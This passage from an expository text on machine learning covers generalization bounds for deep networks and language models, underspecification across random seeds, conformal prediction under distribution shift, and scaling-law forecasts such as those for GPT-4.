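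Neither quantity depends on the actual labels, so a bound based on them is the same for random and true labels. When small Inception trains on random labels, its error on new images is 90 percentage points higher than its training error, so a valid bound on this gap must be at least 90 points. With the true labels, the actual gap is 14 points.

Uniform stability limits how much the model can change when one training example is replaced. Zhang and colleagues point out that this condition has the same defect, since it doesn't depend on the labels either.

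### A bound from the length of a description

The simplest bound that distinguishes the two cases uses the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. Suppose a file of k bits describes it, in a format that the analyst chose before seeing the data. There are at most 2^k such models. For any one of them, fixed in advance, the true error exceeds the training error on n independent examples by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

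Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the analyst needs a limit that holds for all 2^k models at once. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^k × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05 for a linear model with ten inputs and a constant, which has 11 weights of 32 bits each. For a network with 1.6 million such weights, the bound is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the network's bound is vacuous, meaning it adds nothing to what we already knew.

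A network's error on new data can be small even when the bound on it is vacuous. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that low complexity, stability or a flat minimum can be sufficient for a small error, but none is necessary.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a more flexible version. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every possible model h a share P(h), with the shares summing to at most 1. The bound then contains ln(1/P(h)) in place of k ln 2. The proof is the same, except that each model gets the fraction P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. If models that compress to short files get large shares, a network with millions of weights can have a good bound if its trained weights compress well. The shares don't have to reflect any belief about which model is right, because the bound still holds when they are chosen poorly,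 though it is looser.

Random labels can't be compressed well. The CIFAR-10 training images have 10^50,000 possible labelings, or about 2^166,000, so for almost all of these labelings, a model that fits every label needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The bound on the model's error is then above 1. A valid bound has to be high here, because the model only guesses on new images. True labels have regularities, so a much shorter description may fit them.

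To limit the gap to 0.5, the file can't exceed about 4.5 kilobytes, while the weights of small Inception take up 6.6 megabytes. The limit is looser when the model makes no training errors, because the true error is then at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root.

### Randomised and compressed networks

PAC-Bayes bounds need fewer bits because they apply to a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q. Their main term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a distribution P that the analyst chose before seeing the data. Suppose P treats all 2³² values of a weight as equally likely, and 2²⁴ of them work about equally well. If Q is uniform over those 2²⁴ values, the weight adds only 8 bits to the divergence, whereas it would add 32 if Q picked a single value. Flat minima therefore give better bounds, since the weights there can vary without raising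 the loss much.

Wilson cites Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 obtained a non-vacuous bound of this kind for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their bound was vacuous when the labels were noisy. They bounded the average error of the randomised network, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single network with fixed weights.

Compression bounds do cover a network with fixed weights. One method starts from random weights and trains them only along a small number of random directions. The file then stores the coordinates along those directions, rounded to a few levels, and the seed that generated the starting weights and the directions. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2022 to prove that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 95 per cent probability. That guarantee covers the compressed network,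 but Wilson argues that such networks often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, so the bounds still concern models of practical interest.

Held-out data gives a simpler and tighter guarantee for someone who only wants to certify a network's error. Small Inception with both aids misclassified 10.95 per cent of 10,000 test images. If those images played no part in choosing the network, its true error is below 12.2 per cent with 95 per cent probability. The other bounds are mainly useful because they can explain why the error is low.

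### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token. This loss can be arbitrarily large, but the bounds above require a limited range. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 per cent weight on uniform guessing, the loss never exceeds 19 bits.

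The researchers treated each document as one example because the tokens in a document depend on each other. They trained GPT-2 models in a highly compressed form and bounded the models' average loss per token on a new document. For the version with 124 million weights, the loss bound was 12.12 bits, compared with 15.62 bits for uniform guessing. The bound on the share of tokens it predicts wrongly was 96.4 per cent.

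An ordinary GPT-2 model of the same size had a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text, but a bound of 70.76. The compressed model, which has the guarantee, had a loss of 10.53 and often produced ungrammatical text, so few people would deploy it.

To cover better models, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents as data points in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). Their proof uses an inequality for martingales, which allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, using public versions whose weights had been rounded to two, three or four bits after training. At two bits, the 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the bound is about 0.2, which is then multiplied by the range of the loss.

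Rounding still changes the model, but people use rounded models and get good text from them. The theorem's weakness is that it bounds the average loss only for contexts from the training text, with the next token after each one drawn again. After "The capital of France is", a new draw would almost always give the same token, so a model could do well by memory alone. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most contexts leave the next token uncertain enough for the bound to be informative, but they acknowledge that it doesn't cover new contexts.

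Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same quantity with a sharper inequality. Their guarantee covers a rounded model whose predictions are mixed with uniform guessing. Write C for the number of bits in the rounded weights times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a negligible term, the gap between this model's expected loss and the original model's training loss is at most

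C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, C is about 1/9 and the bound is about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11.

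Finzi and colleagues note that the gap is extremely small in practice when a model sees each text only once or a few times. Their bound is far too loose to predict this gap, but it helps explain why larger models don't overfit more. If the training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, C stays the same while Σ and the rounding term fall, so the bound gets tighter.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts about 10,000 active features instead of weights. With 200,000 calibration tokens, its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. The bound rises to 20.11 bits with 32,000 tokens. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives bounds for training in which a program can check the model's answers.

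*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers choosing a prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed. Only the prompt depends on the examples, so only its length counts toward the bound, and the bound covers the model as deployed. A 50-token prompt takes about 780 bits, which gives a bound of 0.52 with 1,000 examples but a vacuous 1.65 with 100. The paper therefore uses more informative priors, which can assign the chosen prompt a higher probability in advance. If that probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰, the bound for 1,000 examples falls to 0.27.

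### A data set on which a good classifier fails

Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, a limit on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every model in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some published bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time. Training on ten times as much data cut the test error by almost two thirds but made two well-known bounds nearly five times larger, because the weights moved further from their starting values.

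They then proved that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. Each example in their construction combines a short list of numbers that reveals the class with a much longer list of random noise. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, so its weights for the noise are a sum of the noise in the training examples, with signs set by their labels.

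In their scaling, the first part adds 4 to the score for the correct class. For a new example, the noise adds a random amount, typically about 1 if there are 1,000 times as many noise inputs as training examples. For a training example, the noise adds about 32, because that example's own noise is in the sum. The classifier is therefore right on the training examples and on almost all new ones.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, lowers the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction δ of data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. It therefore can't exclude each classifier's own bad data set, and must be close to 1 even if every classifier in the class has a tiny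 true error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error was low, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The theorem covers two-sided limits, the kind that existing methods provide. Nagarajan and Kolter show that it also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds. It doesn't rule out success when training includes a penalty on large weights. Nagarajan and Kolter chose the data to make the argument work, and they conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave similarly.

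If so, a bound on a compressed network might not extend to the original. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few nonzero weights and a good bound, yet no uniform bound can cover the original classifier. An analyst can use fresh data to bound the original's error, which is at most the simpler classifier's error plus the share of new inputs on which the two disagree. Measuring that share requires no labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also obtains bounds through certifiable surrogates.

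### Linear models that fit noise

A linear model with more weights than examples can fit random labels too. Suppose an analyst has 100 sales of identical houses, each worth $300,000, with noise of $20,000 in the recorded prices. Her model has a constant and a million irrelevant inputs, each randomly 0.001 or −0.001. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit every price exactly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

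That setting uses the constant to fit almost all of what the prices have in common, because using the irrelevant inputs instead would make the sum of squares about a hundred times as large. The irrelevant inputs fit the rest of each price. For a new house, their effects nearly cancel and typically change the estimate by only about 200 dollars. The estimate is around 297,000 dollars even though the model has fitted all the noise, which is an example of benign overfitting.

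Overfitting is much less benign when the model has only just enough weights to fit the data. With n examples, d weights and independent standard normal inputs, the noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the expected test error when d is below n − 1, as given earlier for least squares. When d is above n + 1 and gradient descent starts from zero, the noise adds σ²n/(d − n − 1).

| Weights, with 100 examples | Error added by noise, in units of σ² |
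|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 examples and about 100 weights, a model needs very large weights to match the noise. With many more weights, it can match the noise using small ones. This is one cause of double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model gains weights. The second fall isn't guaranteed. With 1,000 independent inputs, 100 examples leave nine tenths of the directions in weight space undetermined, so the model misses most of the information in those inputs. Extra inputs help if they repeat information that the others carry, as in a linear model that Wilson uses, where every input is the correct answer plus its own noise. He shows double descent in that model and in an 18-layer residual network, and traces the effect to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

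Zhang and colleagues also tested models that are linear in fixed features. One that fitted every MNIST training label had a test error of 1.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the error was 46 per cent with features computed directly from the pixels and 17 per cent with features from a network of random, untrained filters. Small Inception, also without aids, had an error of 14 per cent. A small sum of squared weights doesn't explain these results by itself, because when better features halved the error on MNIST, the square root of that sum rose from about 220 to 390.

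Wilson concludes that fitting noise while predicting well is neither unique to deep networks nor especially mysterious. He attributes it to soft inductive biases, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but training favours simple fits. A polynomial of degree 150 behaves this way if the coefficients of higher powers are penalised more. It fits a simple curve when one matches the data, but can also fit pure noise. He also reports that Gaussian processes, a kernel method, reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

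He grants that deep networks differ in other ways, above all in learning their own features, and says it is an open question why larger ones seem to favour more compressible solutions. Feature learning matters for guarantees. With fixed features, an analyst can calculate from the inputs alone, before training, how far the noise will spread to new estimates. A deep network's features depend on the labels and the training run, so the analyst can't do that calculation until after training.

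## Networks with equal test scores that behave differently on new data

Held-out scores, like the bounds for networks that can fit random labels, apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. On data from another source, such as photographs from a new camera, two networks with the same held-out score can perform very differently, even if the same program trained both on the same examples.

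*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which of these models the analyst gets. The seed is the number a program uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples.

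The paper's simplest case is an epidemic model with two parameters. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If early case counts grow at 0.2 per day, they fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But at the peak, 30 per cent of the population is infectious under the first pair and 4.5 per cent under the second.

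### Image classifiers that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, by continuing its training on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. These runs differed only in the seed and the distribution of the random starting values.

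All the networks were then run on stress tests, which check behaviour that held-out data can't reveal. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's held-out photographs with artificial damage. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
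|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied between runs more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on held-out photographs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on held-out photographs. Held-out accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the sets of damaged images, so it did not help in choosing a network that classifies such images well. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but on images with reduced contrast its accuracy varied more between runs than ResNet-50's did.

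The ObjectNet results are less striking. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25 per cent of the ImageNet photographs in the same classes. Lower accuracy probably explains part of this increase, because the networks misclassify three out of four ObjectNet photographs and can give different wrong answers for the same one.

### Medical networks and a linear risk score

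One of the medical networks detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies from different random starts, using photographs from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth type. The AUC, the probability that a network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on held-out photographs from the familiar cameras. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 from the familiar cameras, but sampling noise would rarely produce so large a difference in variation (p = 0.007).

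The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on one of the four skin types tested varied more between copies than expected by chance (p = 0.03), while the variation on the other three was consistent with noise. With four tests, noise alone would produce at least one result like this about 11 per cent of the time.

A third network predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, from the hospital records of about 700,000 patients. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three designs. On held-out records, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests that aren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes mostly alter hospital routines and leave the patients'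 health much the same. The scores fell and differed more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on held-out records, so relying on the time of day was unnecessary.

Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of variants, with one from each such group. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British participants. On non-British participants, their errors varied much more, and a model's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other (correlation 0.135). But here the choice of inputs caused the variation. Least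 squares has a single solution once the inputs are fixed and none is redundant.

### How much of the variation is luck

Some of the difference between two test scores is luck with the particular test images. To separate this luck from real differences, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, and some runs exceeded 95 per cent. He split the test images into two halves, and the quarter of runs with the best scores on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited data from the same source had a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs.

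Jordan also trained 1,000 18-layer networks on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on data from the same source as ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings instead of photographs. So one run of a stable training procedure is usually enough if the network will only be used on data like its training data. On data from other sources, the runs differ more in true accuracy, and Jordan found no explanation for this.

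The procedure has to be stable. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small language task, true accuracy varied between runs by 2.08 points even without a shift. A linear model with a penalty on large weights varied by less than 0.01 points on CIFAR-10, as expected when every run approaches the same minimum.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) found a pattern much like the retina result in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained the same network four times with different random seeds to grade diabetic eye disease, and measured agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement averaged 0.882 (standard deviation 0.009) on images from the training collection and 0.410 (standard deviation 0.057) on a different collection. On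 the new collection, the four networks found between 16 and 35 per cent of the cases that needed referral. The network that found 35 per cent had found 93 per cent in the training collection. Adjusting the network's thresholds with correct grades from the new collection recovered only about a third of the lost agreement. The study covers one small network and one pair of collections.

In other medical studies, the effect of the seed varies. In *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, the spread between five seeds was two to four times as large on outside data. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours in scans from another source. For the tumour core, changing one system's seed mattered as much as switching systems, but for the whole tumour the seed mattered far less. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026),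 two of four chest X-ray networks barely changed with the seed.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked inside the network for a cause of such differences. They trained 278 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks had different random seeds, but their final losses all lay within a 5 per cent band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out an angle defined by four cities, which were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy was 89 per cent on new examples of this kind, but accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent on examples that mixed the two regions.

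The 27 networks with the lowest loss before fine-tuning included only two of the 15 that later did best on mixed examples. When the networks were ranked instead by how well their inner layers encoded the map of cities, the top tenth included seven of the 15. Yang and Park then trained two poor networks to copy the inner activations of a good one, which raised their accuracy on mixed examples from about 7 per cent to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to copy the good network's outputs had no such effect.

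The task is artificial, and pretraining large language models many times is expensive, but Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of question reached 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in a control. *PolyPythias* (2025) finds that language modelling is largely stable across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions.

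On some tasks, networks trained from different seeds fall into separate groups. A classifier of bracket sequences can learn to check that the brackets nest correctly, or only that there are equally many of each kind. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses such sequences to determine which rule each classifier learned. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds a similar split when networks that have learned addition are tested on longer numbers than they trained on. At many model sizes, the scores form a high group and a low group, so the average over seeds may be far from nearly every network's score.

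An analyst can measure the problem by training several models and comparing them. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a few sufficiently varied models can be enough to estimate how often equally good models disagree about individual people. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between random seeds to the usual statistical comparison of two medical-imaging models, so stronger evidence is needed to call one better. Neither method shows which model to trust on new data, and models that agree may all be wrong.

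### ReLU networks far from their data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any straight line out from the origin. If the input x is multiplied by a growing number t, a first-layer unit computes max(0, t(w · x) + b). Once t is large enough, the expression inside never changes sign again, so the unit stays on or stays off. The same happens in each later layer, until the network's output is a linear function of t. The network therefore can't follow a relationship that keeps curving far from the training data.

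The slope of that line can depend on the seed. Suppose the sales records stop at 400 square metres, and one unit in a price network computes max(0, area − 500). The unit outputs zero for every recorded sale, so plain gradient descent never changes its random starting weights. In one run, those weights might add 1,000 dollars to the estimate for every square metre above 500, and in another they might subtract 1,000. The two networks could agree on every house in the records, including those held out for testing, and still differ by 200,000 dollars on a house of 600 square metres.

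A yes-or-no classifier with score s gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the score keeps rising or falling in a straight line, the probability approaches 1 or 0, so the classifier becomes extremely confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident in this way.

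A linear classifier has the same fault. Suppose its score for a house selling within a month is 0.02 × (area − 100). The probability is then 73 per cent at 150 square metres, 99.8 per cent at 400 and 99.999998 per cent at 1,000, even if the analyst has no record of a house that large. But she can foresee this from the formula, because the score rises by 0.02 per square metre everywhere, which puts every house above about 330 square metres over 99 per cent. For a ReLU network with many inputs, she would have to find the straight line that the score eventually follows in each direction, and there are far too many directions to check.

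Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this also keeps confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. Confidence can still be much too high, and Hein and colleagues developed a training method that lowers it far from the data with little effect on test error. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Both methods are of limited use for photographs from a new camera, which have ordinary pixel values and may lie close to the training data.

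### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

No training method can guarantee accuracy on new problems without an assumption that links them to the old ones. Suppose two cities have identical prices for houses under 200 square metres, and an analyst has records only for those houses. In one city, a house of 400 square metres costs 660,000 dollars, and in the other it costs 826,000. The records are the same, so any method gives the same estimate in both cities. That estimate must be wrong by at least 83,000 dollars in one of them.

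Giving a range instead of a single estimate doesn't avoid the problem. A range that is right in both cities must be at least 166,000 dollars wide. A third city with the same records could have any other price for the large house, so a range that is certain to be right in every possible city would have to include every possible price.

Linear models and deep networks both rely on assumptions when applied to new data. A linear model assumes that the line continues, which is easy to state and to discuss with a surveyor, but a deep network's assumption depends on its weights and sometimes on its random seed.

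### Conformal prediction

The strongest response to this problem is conformal prediction, which gives any model a guaranteed error range under a single assumption about the data. Suppose the analyst has trained a price model and has calibration data from 999 further sales that she did not use for training. She calculates the size of the model's error on each of these sales and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th smallest is 45,000 dollars, her range for the next house is the model's estimate plus or minus 45,000 dollars.

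This range contains the actual price with a probability of 90 per cent. If nothing distinguishes the next house from the 999 calibration sales, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when all 1,000 errors are sorted from smallest to largest (assuming no ties). Its error is below the 900th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is at most 900, which has probability 900/1,000.

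Like the guarantee from held-out failure rates, this one holds for both linear models and deep networks, and even for a rule that values every house at $300,000, though a poor model needs a wider range.

The assumption is that the errors are exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are sales picked at random from one year's register, even though no sale can be picked twice. Sales in date order during a boom aren't exchangeable, because the later ones tend to have larger errors.

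The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all houses. Suppose 5 per cent of the houses are large, and the range contains the price for 94 per cent of ordinary houses but only 14 per cent of large ones. The overall figure is still 90 per cent, but it is of little use to the owner of a large house. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) distinguishes this marginal guarantee from a conditional one, which would hold for each input separately. A range of fixed width tends to be too narrow for inputs that are hard to predict and too wide for easy ones.

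The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. If the sales are independent, the true coverage for a given set of 999 usually lies between 88 and 92 per cent. An analyst who wants high confidence of at least 90 per cent coverage can use a slightly larger error, the 916th smallest, which gives that coverage for more than 95 per cent of calibration sets.

### Conformal prediction after a shift

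Suppose the bank starts lending on more large houses, so that they make up half of the new cases instead of 5 per cent. If coverage remains 94 per cent for ordinary houses and 14 per cent for large ones, overall coverage falls from 90 to 54 per cent. The analyst cannot detect this fall from the calibration data. To keep a guarantee, the analyst has to replace exchangeability with another assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

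She might assume that only the mix of houses has changed, and that prices for each kind of house follow the same distribution as before. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts a 2019 proof by Tibshirani and colleagues that reweighting the calibration errors then restores the guarantee. Each error's weight is that kind of house's share of the new data divided by its share of the calibration data, which is 10 for large houses and about 0.53 for ordinary ones. The range grows until it covers at least 80 per cent of large houses, since otherwise overall coverage couldn't reach 90 per cent.

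The analyst needs these weights and usually has to estimate them. She also needs calibration sales of every kind that occurs in the new data. Her 999 sales include about 50 large houses. If they included none, reweighting could not help. It also would not help if a new tax changed the price of every house.

She might instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. The total variation distance between two sources is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that if this distance is at most ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ. In the bank's case, the distance is 0.45, so the theorem guarantees 45 per cent coverage, and the actual coverage is 54 per cent. She can't determine ρ from the old data. Detecting a shift during use is a separate problem, which matters for certified systems.

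*C-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar bound to a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88 per cent. Coverage stayed well above the guaranteed minimum even on difficult science questions. But that minimum falls as new questions become less like the calibration problems, so coverage could be above it and still be below 88 per cent.

Unlabelled data from the new source can also help recover lost coverage. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate using the classifier's own guesses as labels for the new images. They prove lower bounds on coverage that depend on the classifier's loss on the old data and how far the images in each class have shifted. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, a version of the method recovered some of the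 lost coverage but gave larger sets of possible labels for each image.

Using a model can itself cause a shift. If sellers see the bank's estimates and change their asking prices, later sales no longer come from the source that produced the calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* deals with the same problem in groups of machines that plan around each other's predicted movements. Conformal prediction sets their safety margins, but new margins change how the machines move, which changes the errors the margins have to cover.

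## Forecasting a large language model before it is trained

The biggest training runs for large language models are too expensive to repeat or to tune by trial and error, so developers train a series of smaller models and extrapolate from the results to forecast the large one. They can often forecast its loss closely, but its scores on particular tasks are much harder to forecast. They still rely on testing the finished model to find out how it behaves in particular situations.

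### A straight line above a floor

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the final losses of models trained with different amounts of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common form is

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict text: after "She was born in", many words are possible. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

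log(loss − floor) = log A − α × log(compute)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. An analyst who knew the floor could fit the line by least squares, as she did with the house prices.

The exponent α is usually small. If α = 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute leaves 1,000^(−0.05), or 71 per cent, of the loss above the floor. Halving that part of the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

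In practice the analyst has to estimate the floor along with A and α, and small runs reveal little about it. Set the compute of the smallest run to 1, and compare two laws:

- loss = 1.5 + 2 × compute^(−0.05)
- loss = 3.5 × compute^(−0.0264), which has no floor

As compute grows from 1 to 1,000, the two differ by at most about 0.012. After a further ten-thousandfold increase, they differ by 0.11. The analyst therefore needs very precise results from small runs to choose between them.

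A scaling law gives a prediction without a guarantee, but the prediction can be far more accurate than the proved bounds for language models. It forecasts only the loss at the end of training, while the central flow tracks the path of a single run.

### The forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known test of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. The forecast was highly accurate.

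OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. The forecast used the average of −log(pass rate), which fell roughly as compute^(−k) for the smaller models. If k = 0.2, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute divides this average by four, which raises a pass rate of 10 per cent to 56 per cent.

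This method needs a starting pass rate above zero, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and, before GPT-4 finished training, recorded forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

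These forecasts are good evidence for one company's training method. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees several examples in which good bets won money and bad bets lost it. The model then has to judge a bet with a misleading outcome, such as a bad bet that paid off. The right answer depends on the odds when the person took the bet, but the examples also fit the simpler rule that winning bets were right. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extended the earlier results would have forecast a change in the wrong direction.

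### From loss to task scores

Most users care about what a model can do, and its loss is only indirect evidence of that. A downstream scaling law is meant to forecast a task score from the loss. In the best case, the score is a linear function of a simple transformation of the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much around the trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

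Comparing models trained on different collections of text requires measuring their loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained on two collections followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but one collection looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension, switching between these texts reversed which collection looked better. The models and their task scores were the same whichever text they used to measure loss.

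The details of a test can also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. For one set of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in the first study but improved smoothly in the second. One difference between the studies was the number of answer choices. For another task, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models' losses covered too narrow a range.

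The figure of 39 per cent comes from one study's models and choice of tasks, so it isn't a failure rate for forecasts of today's largest models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these problems, and note that models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores. But an analyst can't assume that scores on a task will scale smoothly just because the loss does.

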